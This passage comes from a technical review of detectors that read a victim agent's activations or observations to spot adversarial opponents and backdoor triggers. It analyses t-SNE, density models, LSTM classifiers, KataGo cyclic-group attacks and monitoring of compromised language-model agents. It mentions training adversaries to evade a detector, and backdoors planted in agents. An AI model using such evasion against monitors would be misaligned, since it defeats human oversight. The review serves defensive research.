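The plots cannot show how well a detector would separate the opponents, partly because Gleave and colleagues chose the perplexity by how the plots looked. They tried eight values from 5 to 1,000 and kept 250 because it gave the clearest picture with a moderate number of distinct clusters. This is a sensible way to make a readable plot, but it favours settings that make groups look distinct.

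t-SNE can also exaggerate gaps. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot does not reveal how strongly the original data are clustered or how extreme their outliers are. One reason is that adding the same constant c to every squared distance leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the formula's numerator and every term of its denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels.

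Suppose the squared distance is 1 between vectors in the same group and 2 between vectors in different groups. Vectors in different groups are then about 41% farther apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 102, which shrinks the difference to about 0.5%. t-SNE computes the same weights in both cases, so it can draw the same map. Independent noise spread over many dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance, so it has roughly this effect.

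*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. The separate groups in the *Kick and Defend* plot are therefore what we would expect if the activations were far apart in 128 dimensions, but much weaker clustering could produce a similar plot.

The wide scatter of the adversary's points may also be an artifact of t-SNE, which adjusts σᵢ to the local density of the data. The area that points cover on the map therefore does not reliably reflect their spread in the original space. Comparing the variance of the original activation vectors for each opponent would test this directly. If the scatter is real, it would suggest that the adversary puts the network into many abnormal states rather than just one.

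t-SNE is also hard to use as a detector. It positions all the vectors jointly, so the adversary's data helped determine the map. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new vector on an existing map, whereas a fitted Gaussian mixture can score one immediately.

### Replications and later attacks

Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated and informal web article, repeats both analyses with new adversaries trained against the same released victims. The team reports that its adversary won 71% of episodes in *You Shall Not Pass*, compared with 86% in the original study. In the team's t-SNE plots, the adversaries again produced different activations in the victims' networks than normal opponents did. The team warns that the plots don't support numerical conclusions, so it also fitted a Gaussian mixture.

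That mixture gave broadly the same result as the original. Activations against other normal opponents were moderately probable, while those against adversaries were very improbable "in most of the cases". The article does not discuss the exceptions this wording implies. It also does not mention *Sumo Humans* as a special case, so it is unclear whether normal wrestlers would again get high anomaly scores. Like the original study, it reports no alarm threshold or error rates.

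Newer attacks may affect the network differently. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) introduces attacks that use imitation learning and plots victims' activations in four MuJoCo games. Victims' activations against the new adversaries fall in different regions of the t-SNE maps from their activations against earlier ones, and the paper links this difference to the new attacks' better results. The plots have the limitations already described, so they are weak evidence for that explanation, but they give a defender reason to doubt that all adversaries produce the same abnormal activity.

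No formal replication from 2025 or 2026 of the density experiment appears to exist. In slides for a later talk, Gleave and colleagues still listed detection by density modelling as future work. They also noted that they had tested only one suite of games and only victims trained by self-play, and that the adversary's actions had a relatively simple effect on what the victim observed.

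## Does it help to train the detector on known adversaries?

Training a detector on labelled recordings of adversaries can make it much more accurate against those adversaries, but can also make it worse than a density model against new ones. Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained a classifier on kickers' activations in *Kick and Defend*, recorded against both normal and adversarial goalkeepers. During live play, it recognised the adversaries in 92.4% of episodes. The training data included all of those adversaries, so the result does not show how well the classifier would recognise a new one.

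### What labels add

Unlike a density model, a classifier estimates the probability that an activation vector *x* came from play against an adversary. If its training data contain equal numbers of normal and adversarial vectors, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(adversary | x) / P(normal | x)] = log p_adv(x) − log p_normal(x)

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is the ideal score. The classifier can learn this ratio without modelling either density in all 128 dimensions. But p_adv describes only the adversaries in the training data, and a new adversary may produce activations with a very different density.

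An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 128 activations are independent in normal play, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a known adversary raises the average of one unit to 3. The ideal classifier for this adversary uses only that unit, with the score 3x₁ − 4.5. The density model uses the sum of all 128 squared activations. With both thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the detection rates for single timesteps are:

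| Adversary's effect on the activations | Classifier | Density model |
|---|---|---|
| Known: raises the unit by 3 | 91% | 14% |
| New: lowers the same unit by 3 | Almost 0% | 14% |
| New: raises a different unit by 3 | 5% | 14% |
| New: raises a different unit by 10 | 5% | Over 99% |

The density model does poorly against the known adversary because a shift of 3 adds only 9 to a sum that already varies with a standard deviation of 16. The classifier avoids this noise by ignoring the other 127 units, so it can't detect an adversary that affects one of them. When the new adversary lowers the original unit, the classifier assigns a higher probability than usual to normal play.

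*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compares detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies, using clothing images, satellite data and recordings of radio misuse. Labels improved detection of some types of anomaly and worsened it for others. The paper uses the term "relative scoring bias" for the difference between two detectors' detection rates at the same false alarm rate. In the example, labels raise the detection rate by 77 percentage points for the known adversary and lower it by about 95 for the last one.

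### Classifying single timesteps

Caulfield Curley and colleagues used three of the released kickers as victims. Each kicker played 500 episodes against each of three adversarial goalkeepers and three normal ones, for a total of 4,500 adversarial and 4,500 normal episodes. Gleave and colleagues had trained each adversary against one kicker, so only three of the nine adversarial pairings matched an adversary with its intended victim. A goalkeeper labeled "adversarial" was therefore trained as an adversary but may not confuse the kicker it faces.

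The simplest classifiers received the 128 activations from one timestep and predicted which kind of goalkeeper the kicker was facing. The researchers used 70% of the data for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

| Method | How it classifies a vector | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Combines the votes of many decision trees | 99.9% | 71.1% |
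| k-nearest neighbours | Uses the labels of the most similar training vectors | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Logistic regression | Compares a weighted sum with a threshold | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Fits a separate Gaussian to each unit for each class | 56.9% | 56.8% |

These test results are weaker than they look. Adversarial episodes lasted 296 timesteps on average and normal ones 184, so about 62% of timesteps were adversarial. Unless the researchers balanced the two classes, which they do not report doing, a classifier that labelled every timestep adversarial would score about 62%. The random forest scored only nine points higher, and it wrongly labelled many normal timesteps as adversarial.

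In a t-SNE plot by Caulfield Curley and colleagues, the adversarial and normal activations overlap considerably, and they conclude that the attacks resemble normal behaviour with small changes. But they appear to have combined data from all three kickers, whereas Gleave and colleagues plotted one victim at a time and found a clear separation. The kickers' networks were trained separately, so unit 40 in one network need not have the same function as unit 40 in another. Combining their activations could therefore hide a difference that is clear within each network. Training a separate single-step classifier for each kicker would show whether combining the data reduced accuracy.

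### Using the whole episode

Accuracy rose to 98.0% when Caulfield Curley and colleagues classified whole episodes with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Each cell *c* follows the rule

c(t) = f(t) c(t − 1) + i(t) g(t)

Here g(t) is new information from the current timestep, i(t) controls how much of it enters the cell, and f(t) controls how much of the old content remains. The network learns to compute all three from the current activations and its previous output. A final layer turns the output from the last timestep into a number between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (normal).

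The LSTM had 100 cells, and the researchers trained it for ten passes through the training data. They scaled every activation to between 0 and 1, padded shorter episodes to 500 timesteps, and added a layer that makes the LSTM skip the padding. They kept the software's default settings and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

The improvement from 71% to 98% may have come from the LSTM having far more evidence than the single-step classifiers, rather than from the order of the activations. If a single-step classifier were right 71% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 35 timesteps would be right more than 99% of the time. Real errors are correlated between neighbouring timesteps, so voting would help less, but Caulfield Curley and colleagues do not report how much. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a defender needs an LSTM or could average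 the scores of a simpler classifier. A density model could also gain from averaging, so comparing its single-timestep scores with the LSTM's 98% would be unfair.

### Making a decision during play

A victim needs a warning before the episode ends, so Caulfield Curley and colleagues ran the LSTM at every timestep on all the activations so far and averaged its last 35 predictions. They classified the opponent as an adversary if the average was below 0.05 and as normal if it was above 0.8. If the average stayed between these values until the end, they counted the episode as undecided.

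The rule makes it harder to raise an alarm than to declare the opponent normal. Two predictions of 1 among the last 35 keep the average above 0.05 and so prevent a decision of "adversary", whereas the average can still exceed 0.8 with six predictions of 0. The stricter alarm threshold suits a victim that plays worse after a false alarm, but it also makes it easier to mistake an adversary for a normal opponent.

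The researchers tested this rule on 250 episodes. The published percentages correspond to 127 adversarial episodes and 123 normal ones.

| True opponent | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Average point of correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% | 35.9% of the episode |
| Normal | 96.7% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 64.2% of the episode |

The detector takes a much larger percentage of the episode to reach a decision when the goalkeeper is normal, mostly because normal episodes are shorter. Multiplying these percentages by the average episode lengths gives roughly 106 timesteps for adversaries and 118 for normal goalkeepers. Three of the five undecided episodes lasted fewer than 40 timesteps, which left little time for the average to settle.

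Caulfield Curley and colleagues also tried upper thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. With 0.7, the classifier made seven wrong decisions, compared with one at 0.8. With 0.9, it still made one, but left 55 episodes undecided instead of five. The counts for 0.8 match the accuracy reported for the final rule, so the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 250 episodes. That would make the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic.

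### Results inside the running agent

In a larger test, the classifier ran inside the kickers during play. Each of the nine adversarial and nine normal pairings played another 500 episodes.

| True opponent | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Measured over whole episodes, the detection rate is 92.4% and the false alarm rate is 2.6%. These rates are more useful than the earlier ones because they come from 9,000 new episodes. A matching classifier that used the victim's observations instead of its activations had similar accuracy.

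The upper threshold used for these results is unclear. The full paper gives 0.9, but *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), a shorter account of the same study, gives 0.8. The low share of undecided episodes fits 0.8 better, since 0.9 left 22% of episodes undecided in the earlier test.

The classifier mistook an adversary for a normal goalkeeper in about 216 of the 4,500 adversarial episodes (4.8%), after making no such mistake in the 127 episodes of the earlier test. If the error rate had been 4.8% in both tests, there would be about a 0.2% chance of seeing no errors in 127 independent episodes. The researchers do not explain the change. They also combine the results for all nine pairings, which could hide a serious weakness in one of them. If all 216 mistakes came from one pairing, the classifier would be wrong in 43% of that pairing's episodes.

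In this system, the classifier's first decision is final, so if it detects an adversary, the kicker uses masking for the rest of the episode. A detector that kept running, perhaps to cancel a false alarm, would also have to classify activations unlike those it was trained on, because masking changes the victim's observations and therefore its activations, and the training recordings contain no masked play.

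*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) studied a similar problem in a simulated chase, where two pursuers tried to identify the kind of evader they faced and chose their own policy accordingly. A classifier trained on fixed pairs of policies became less accurate after about five timesteps, probably because its guesses had changed how the pursuers played. A classifier trained on games that its own guesses had influenced generally became more accurate as each game went on. A defender who wants to keep monitoring after an alarm could similarly add recordings of masked play to the training data.

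### Could the classifier have used episode length?

Adversarial episodes had a median length of 272.5 timesteps, compared with 171.5 for normal ones. The LSTM skips the padding, but a memory cell can still count timesteps by adding a small amount at each one. Some of the 98.0% accuracy on complete episodes may therefore come from episode length rather than anything unusual in the activations.

Episode length is unlikely to explain the live results. The classifier typically recognised an adversary after about 100 timesteps, before the episode's full length was available as input. A network that relied mainly on length would also treat those 100 timesteps as a short episode. Because short episodes in the training data were more often normal, this should have made adversaries harder to detect early. Length could still have helped with some of the correct decisions about normal goalkeepers.

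Caulfield Curley and colleagues could have tested this by training the LSTM on only the first 100 timesteps of every episode, or by measuring how well episode length alone predicts the label, but they report neither test.

Like the density model, the classifier may be responding partly to the kicker's own fall. Detection happens about a third of the way through the episode, which Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue is long before the adversary succeeds, but they do not report when the kickers lost their balance. The masking test is better evidence. The kickers won more often when they responded to the classifier's alarms, so at least some alarms must have come early enough to help.

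### Adversarial or merely random?

Caulfield Curley and colleagues recorded 500 episodes against a goalkeeper that took random actions to see how random play affects the classifier. They retrained the LSTM for 20 passes to distinguish adversarial, normal and random opponents. The retrained LSTM separated normal goalkeepers from the others accurately, but was only 68% accurate at telling adversarial and random ones apart, compared with 50% for guessing if the two groups were equally large.

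This test was easier than one with an unfamiliar harmless opponent, because the classifier had trained on labelled examples of random play, but the classifier still had difficulty telling random play from an adversary. That result agrees with the density experiment by Gleave and colleagues, in which random play made the victim's activations nearly as improbable as the adversary did. The researchers do not report how often the original two-class version would have mistaken a random goalkeeper for an adversary.

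This comparison may be especially hard in *Kick and Defend* because random goalkeepers win many episodes, so they may disrupt the kicker in some of the same ways as an adversary. Repeating the three-way comparison in *You Shall Not Pass*, where the random blocker almost never wins, would be a better test of whether a classifier can distinguish activations that lead to mistakes from activations that are only unusual.

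Caulfield Curley and colleagues consider the confusion unimportant. They argue that real opponents seldom act randomly and that a kicker that wrongly masks a random goalkeeper will probably win anyway, so they recommend leaving random play out of future classifiers. This is reasonable if random opponents are the only concern, but a beginner or an agent from another training run could also produce unusual activations without playing randomly. The experiment included no such opponent, and its low false alarm rate applies only to the three normal goalkeepers used in training.

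### Testing on an attack left out of training

The classifier was trained on the same three adversaries it faced when tested inside the running agent. The test used new episodes, so the classifier could not rely on memorising old ones, but it could still have succeeded by learning how these particular goalkeepers affect the kickers. Training on two adversaries and testing on the third, with each held out in turn, would have measured detection of new adversaries.

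In computer network security, detectors trained on known attacks can miss many attacks of other kinds. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four supervised detectors on records of network traffic and set their thresholds for 1% false alarms. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from the six families they were trained on. Zaro then left each family out of training in turn and tested the detectors on it. Averaged over the six families, the best detector caught 76% of the attacks and the worst caught 23%.

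The detectors still caught more than 90% of known attacks after Zaro modestly altered the attacks, so catching variants of an attack did not mean they would catch a new family. Detecting the same three goalkeepers in new episodes is arguably even easier than detecting altered attacks, because the goalkeepers' policies have not changed.

Training only on normal data does not always solve the problem. Zaro's detectors trained on harmless traffic alone did not close the gap. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) reports a better result, in which a density-based detector found more of the new attacks than a supervised network did but raised more false alarms.

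Supervised detectors can also generalise well. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares supervised and unsupervised detectors that use changes between the layers of a language model. The attacks use triggers, which are inputs that activate harmful behaviour hidden in the model. The best supervised detector, tested on each attack after training without it, reduced the average attack success rate to 5.6%, compared with 9.4% for the unsupervised detector.

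How much training on known adversaries helps probably depends on how closely new attacks resemble the labelled ones. *ADBench* (2022), a comparison of anomaly detectors, found that a few labels help when anomalies form clusters, because a few examples can represent the rest. With other types of anomaly, detectors trained on incomplete labels did worse than the best unsupervised ones. Adversarial opponents may not form a single cluster, so a classifier trained on the original *You Shall Not Pass* adversary might not recognise the later one that tripped the retrained runner.

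An attacker could also avoid detection deliberately. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest creating more deceptive adversaries by penalising them during training whenever a classifier can distinguish them from normal opponents. A real attacker with access to the detector's decisions could do the same.

### Detecting attacks without labels

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) built a detector for a game-playing agent using only normal activations. Their agent crossed a grid while avoiding lava, but they had trained it to walk into the lava whenever extra lava squares formed a cross. They recorded the activations of 64 units over 10,000 episodes without the cross to find each unit's normal range. The detector counted how many activations fell outside these ranges and raised an alarm if the count was too high.

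With ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, the detector flagged 92% of episodes containing the cross and 3% of normal ones. These rates are close to the LSTM's, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Training had deliberately taught the agent's network to respond to the cross, which may make the resulting activations easier to detect than those caused by an adversarial opponent. Vyas and colleagues also tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each and highlighted the most effective combination. Identifying it required examples of the attack, though fitting the ranges did not.

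A defender can run both a classifier and a density model and raise an alarm when either passes its threshold. If each has a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%. In the invented example, this system would catch at least 85% of timesteps against the known adversary, compared with 91% for the classifier alone. It would catch over 99% against the new adversary that raises a different unit by 10, but it would still miss most timesteps against the new adversaries that shift a unit by only 3. Neither of the two robot studies tested such a combination.

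## Why look at activations rather than at what the agent sees?

A victim's network computes its activations from its observations, so the activations contain no information about the opponent that isn't already in the observations. Activations may still be easier to monitor, because a trained network tends to keep the information its policy uses and discard much of the rest. Caulfield Curley and colleagues compared the two directly and found almost no difference. Their classifier was 98.4% accurate on complete episodes with observations and 98.0% with activations.

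### What a network keeps and what it discards

Let C stand for the kind of opponent, and let *o*, h₁ and h₂ be the observation and the two layers of activations in the runner's network. The mutual information I(C; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about C. The network computes h₁ from *o* alone and h₂ from h₁ alone, so

I(C; h₂) ≤ I(C; h₁) ≤ I(C; o)

The data processing inequality implies that an ideal detector with unlimited data could never do better with activations than with observations. A real detector has limited data and a simple model, so it can do better with activations if the network has already removed irrelevant variation.

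An invented example shows how large this benefit could be. Suppose an observation has 384 independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in normal play, and the policy uses only eight of them. One Gaussian model covers all 384 entries and another covers only those eight. With both thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the models flag these shares of timesteps when an opponent shifts one entry by 3:

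| Entry that the opponent shifts | Model of all 384 entries | Model of the eight used entries |
|---|---|---|
| One that the policy uses | 9% | 53% |
| One that the policy ignores | 9% | 5% |

The smaller model is better at detecting the change that can affect the victim, and it doesn't react to the one that can't.

A layer with fewer units than inputs always discards some information, though real networks do not divide their inputs this neatly. If 64 units read 384 numbers, there are at least 320 independent directions δ for which W₁δ = 0. Moving the observation in any of these directions leaves h₁ and everything computed from it unchanged.

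Discarding information can also hurt detection. An adversary might lie down well before it arranges its limbs into the posture that makes the runner fall. If the runner's policy ignores the early movement, only a detector that reads observations rather than activations could use it as a warning.

Activations can also understate how unusual an observation is. Some networks use tanh for φ, which levels off for large inputs. For example, tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(30) is about 1, so an input ten times larger than normal may barely change a unit's activation. More generally, the victim's network was trained to win games, not to separate adversaries from other opponents, so it may not keep the evidence most useful for detection.

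### Victims with memory

In *Kick and Defend* and the sumo games, the victims' networks have a memory, which they update at each timestep:

m(t) = F(m(t − 1), o(t))

The activation of a unit that reads this memory can depend on every observation so far. It may therefore contain more information about the opponent than the current observation does, but never more than the whole sequence of observations.

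Suppose one entry of the observation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal play, and an adversary raises its mean to 0.5. If timesteps are independent, detecting the adversary from this entry at a single timestep gives an AUROC of only 0.64. A memory cell that follows m(t) = 0.9m(t − 1) + 0.1o(t), where o(t) is the entry's value at time t, combines evidence across timesteps, and its AUROC levels off at 0.94. But averaging the entry's last 20 values also gives 0.94, so a defender can get the same improvement without reading the victim's memory.

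Memory can also prolong the effect of a harmless event. The cell in this example still holds about 12% of a disturbance 20 timesteps later, so one odd movement could affect many scores.

A feed-forward layer before the network's memory responds only to the current observation, while one after it can also carry information from earlier timesteps. Gleave and colleagues recorded only feed-forward layers, so their density model may have missed evidence in the memory cells. Fitting a second model that includes those cells would show how much evidence they add.

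### The comparison in *Kick and Defend*

Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained the same kind of LSTM classifier on the agent's 128 activations and, separately, on its observations, which had 384 entries per timestep. The table compares the two sets of results for complete episodes and during play.

| Result | Observations | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete episodes | 98.4% | 98.0% |
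| Adversaries recognised during play | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Adversaries mistaken for normal opponents | 0% | 4.8% |
| Adversaries left undecided | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Normal opponents recognised during play | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Normal opponents mistaken for adversaries | 0% | 2.6% |

The difference on complete episodes is too small to show that either input is better. If the test set contained 15% of the 9,000 recorded episodes, as in the single-timestep experiment, 0.4 percentage points would be about five episodes, and a second training run could easily reverse the order.

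The results during play favour observations more clearly. The observation classifier made no wrong decisions in 9,000 episodes, although it left more adversaries undecided. It labelled an opponent normal only above 0.95, a stricter threshold than the activation classifier's, which partly explains why it never labelled an adversary normal. But its alarm rule was easier to meet, requiring a score below 0.15 where the activation classifier required an average below 0.05, and it still raised no false alarms. Comparing the two at the same false alarm rate would show which is more accurate.

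The choice of classifier made little difference to the kickers' win rate. Against adversaries, kickers that masked the goalkeeper after an alarm won an average of 72.1% of episodes with the observation classifier and 72.5% with the activation classifier.

The comparison suggests that the activations keep nearly all the information this classifier needs, in a third as many numbers. An LSTM with 100 cells has 194,000 parameters when it reads 384 inputs and 91,600 when it reads 128, so a defender with few recordings might prefer activations. But both classifiers were trained on labelled adversaries, and a classifier can learn from labels to ignore irrelevant inputs. A density model has no labels, so it might gain more from the network's filtering. Neither robot study tested this, which would require fitting one density model to observations and another to activations from the same episodes.

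The comparison also cannot show whether a victim's memory helps detection, because the classifier was itself an LSTM. It could remember earlier observations even though each one described a single timestep.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues found that both classifiers did poorly at telling adversarial goalkeepers from random ones, especially the activation classifier. This is some evidence against the idea that activations filter out behavior that is odd but harmless, although random play may not be harmless to these kickers.

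### Explaining an alarm

An alarm is easier to explain if it is based on observations rather than activations. An entry in an observation might be the angle of a knee, whereas the output of unit 42 has no obvious meaning.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues tested which entries their observation classifier relied on by shuffling the values of one entry at a time within each episode and measuring the change in accuracy. Shuffling any single entry changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point, which suggests that many entries carry overlapping evidence. The influential entries included rotations of both knees, the abdomen and the right shoulder.

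Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest that unusual shoulder movement by the goalkeeper may be an important cause of the kicker's failure. The test does not establish this, because an entry in the observation can help identify an adversary without affecting the kicker. It is also unclear whose shoulder is involved, since an observation includes both players' joints. If the shoulder is the kicker's, the classifier may be detecting the kicker's loss of balance.

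### Detectors that read observations and actions

A detector can also monitor how observations change over time, without access to the victim's network. Mittag and colleagues built one that learns from normal episodes how each action changes the state. One model predicts the next state and another reconstructs the previous one. The detector compares how accurately they do this, and its score rises when the comparison departs from its normal value. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.958 across six simulated environments, and a simpler version that only predicted the next state did about as well.

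Those tests covered corrupted observations, faulty actions and changes in the environment's physics, but no adversarial opponents. A detector of this kind might notice a blocker that moves strangely but miss one that lies still in a strange posture, because a motionless body is easy to predict. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that an agent can enter unfamiliar states while each step remains predictable. A density model of either observations or activations could in principle detect the posture itself.

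### Would an activation classifier transfer?

Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that activation classifiers should be easier to transfer to other tasks, because every neural-network agent has activations, while observations are specific to a game. They did not test this, since all their experiments used the same three kickers in one game.

Transfer could be difficult even between two kickers, because units in the same position in separately trained networks can have different functions. Each observation entry, by contrast, describes the same joint for every kicker. A defender could scramble the classifier's inputs without changing any of the kicker's actions by reordering the units in h₁, together with the matching rows of W₁, entries of b₁ and columns of W₂.

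A first test would be to train the classifier on two kickers and try it on the third. Testing it in another game would be harder. Transfer matters less for a density model, because a defender can fit a new one to each victim using only normal play.

The practical advantage of activations is that they can summarise a camera image in far fewer numbers. Caulfield Curley and colleagues conclude that activations are more widely usable because a self-driving car will not have exact measurements of a pedestrian's every joint. But the car's network would compute its activations from the same imprecise sensors, so poor measurements limit both kinds of detector.

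### When the observation looks ordinary

Activations may be most useful when a dangerous observation looks normal. For example, Vyas and colleagues studied a lava-crossing agent in 2024 that had a backdoor, a hidden response planted during training. A cross of lava squares triggered it. Lava squares were an ordinary part of the game, but this arrangement was rare.

Vyas and colleagues first tested a defence that Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, which filters the agent's observations. It learns the main directions in which clean observations vary and removes everything else from new ones. In the game *Breakout*, it removed a trigger that was a white square in a corner of the screen. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, because the altered image still fitted the pattern of normal observations.

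They then compared the activations of 256 units in the lava game when the cross was in view and when the agent's goal was in view, and found statistically significant differences in some units. This fits the success of their detector, which identified up to 92% of episodes with the cross at a 3% false alarm rate.

This is evidence that activations can reveal a trigger made of ordinary parts, but it doesn't show that a detector using observations would have failed on the same task. The observation defence faced a different trigger in a different game, and it was designed to repair images rather than detect triggers. A density model of the lava grids might also have recognised the cross as rare. Another useful test would be to show the cross to an agent without the backdoor. If its activations were equally unusual, the detector would be responding to a rare arrangement rather than to the planted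 behaviour.

A planted trigger may also be easier to detect than an adversarial opponent, because training gives the network a specific response to the trigger. An attacker who controls only an opponent must find a weakness that training left by accident. That opponent can also vary its behaviour throughout an episode, and the victim's network may have no distinct response to it.

### The choice of layer

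In KataGo, two nearly identical observations can lead to very different activations deep in the network. Wang and colleagues studied an adversary that gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, and then captures it. For most of a game like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so it would be useless as an early warning.

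Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions, one with the cycle complete and the other with it broken or incomplete. They changed as little as possible between the two, such as the colour of one stone, and chose pairs where the change barely affected the score and left the best next move the same. They then examined the network layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid with one activation for each point on the board.

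At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. Earlier layers did not differ in this way. In a control pair where the cycle was broken in both positions, moving a stone did not have this effect, so the channels seem to respond to the cycle rather than to just any small change. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on cyclic positions.

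The board contains all the information needed to recognise a cycle, and by the data processing inequality the network's activations can't add any. But whether stones form a loop depends on the connections among many of them, which a density model of raw boards would have to learn to recognise. By layer 26, KataGo's network has already computed something that depends strongly on the cycle. A defender who monitors only an early layer could miss it.

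The error may begin before layer 26. The original and retrained networks already differed noticeably around layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may be strongly affected by the error without being its source.

The result also suggests that a density score for a whole layer could miss a change in only a few channels. Suppose a detector averages each channel over the board, giving 256 numbers that are independent with variance 1 in normal play. If three of them shift by 3, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 27 on average, while its standard deviation in normal play is about 23. With a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 32% of such positions. A detector that used only the three affected channels would flag more than 99%, but the defender would need to know which three to monitor. Wang and colleagues found theirs by studying a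 known attack.

Using every activation would make the fitting problem much worse. The layer has 92,416 activations, so a full covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion distinct entries.

Wang and colleagues did not test any density score. They compared positions, but a large difference between two positions does not show how rare either one is in normal play. The difference was also weaker when KataGo could still save the cyclic group than when the group was already lost, so the signal may be weakest when a warning would be most useful.

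Layer choice also matters in language models. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) monitor groups of language-model agents that cooperate by exchanging messages. Their detector reads each agent's own activations to find out whether an attacker has compromised that agent, for example by hiding instructions in its input or planting false information in its memory. In the games, a detector instead reads the victim's activations to judge a separate opponent. Xu and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when the direction of an agent's activation vector differs too much from that of an average taken during normal work. In one experiment, its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for the final layer, 0.86 for layers 10 to 14 and 0.71 for layers 1 to 4. The final layer may not be the best choice for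 a game-playing victim, because an unusual internal state can still lead to an ordinary action that is wrong for the situation.

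## Why can an unfamiliar but harmless opponent set off the alarm?

A density model fitted to normal play measures how unfamiliar the victim's activations are, not how much danger the victim is in. An unfamiliar but harmless opponent can therefore score nearly as high as an adversary. Recording more normal play would not fix this, because the model would still lack information about opponents outside the recordings.

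### What a density score leaves out

The ideal score for telling adversaries from harmless opponents is the density ratio, also called the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p_adv(x) / p_harmless(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test based on *x* detects more adversaries at the same false alarm rate.

A defender who has recorded only normal play has neither density, only p_normal. If p_normal stands in for p_harmless, the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms:

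log [p_adv(x) / p_normal(x)] = A(x) + log p_adv(x)

A detector that uses only the anomaly score A(x) leaves out the p_adv term. This makes no difference if p_adv is the same everywhere, but otherwise it can change which vectors rank as most suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point to an earlier interpretation of density scoring as this ratio with a uniform density for the anomalies. For the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, a uniform density would mean that adversaries produce every possible activation vector equally often. This is unlikely because real adversaries hold particular postures.

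Using p_normal in place of p_harmless also assumes that every harmless opponent affects the victim as normal ones do. If a fraction ε of harmless opponents are newcomers, the correct density is

p_harmless(x) = (1 − ε) p_normal(x) + ε p_new(x)

Far from normal play, p_normal is almost zero and the ratio becomes p_adv(x) / (ε p_new(x)), which doesn't contain p_normal. The detector raises its alarms in this region, so recordings of normal play don't help decide whether an alarm is correct.

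### An example with three kinds of opponent

Suppose the anomaly scores follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 for normal opponents, 3 for newcomers and 3.5 for adversaries. These numbers are invented. The table shows how often each kind of opponent raises an alarm at two thresholds.

| Opponent | Threshold 1.645 | Threshold 4.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Newcomer | 91% | 5% |
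| Adversary | 97% | 13% |

A defender who tests only normal opponents and adversaries would think the lower threshold works very well, but it flags nearly every newcomer. If the defender raises the threshold until only 5% of newcomers set off the alarm, the detector misses most of the adversaries. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is 0.99 for telling adversaries from normal opponents and 0.64 for telling them from newcomers.

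A single high score can also be misleading. A score of 5 is about 87,000 times more probable against an adversary than against a normal opponent, but only 2.4 times more probable than against a newcomer.

Watching for longer makes false alarms on newcomers more common. If the detector averages 20 independent scores, the threshold for 5% false alarms in normal play drops to about 0.37, and practically every newcomer exceeds it. Averaging also separates newcomers from adversaries better, with an AUROC of 0.94, but to benefit from this, a defender must set the threshold between the two groups, which requires recordings of newcomers. Newcomers also differ from one another, and averaging over an episode doesn't remove those differences.

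### Unfamiliar opponents that rarely win

Gleave and colleagues used the random and motionless opponents to test whether their adversaries won just because they were unfamiliar to the victims. Each won less than 1% of the time in the sumo games and *You Shall Not Pass*, but 30% to 50% of the time in *Kick and Defend*. The researchers concluded that most victims cope with off-distribution observations unless an attacker has optimised those observations.

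*You Shall Not Pass* is the clearest case, because the runner has to reach the finish line whatever the blocker does, and it succeeds against the random blocker even though its activations are unusual. The sumo results are weaker evidence because an untrained wrestler soon falls over and loses, so the victim may not have to do anything difficult. The density experiment included only the random opponent, so it is unknown how unusual the victims' activations are against the motionless one.

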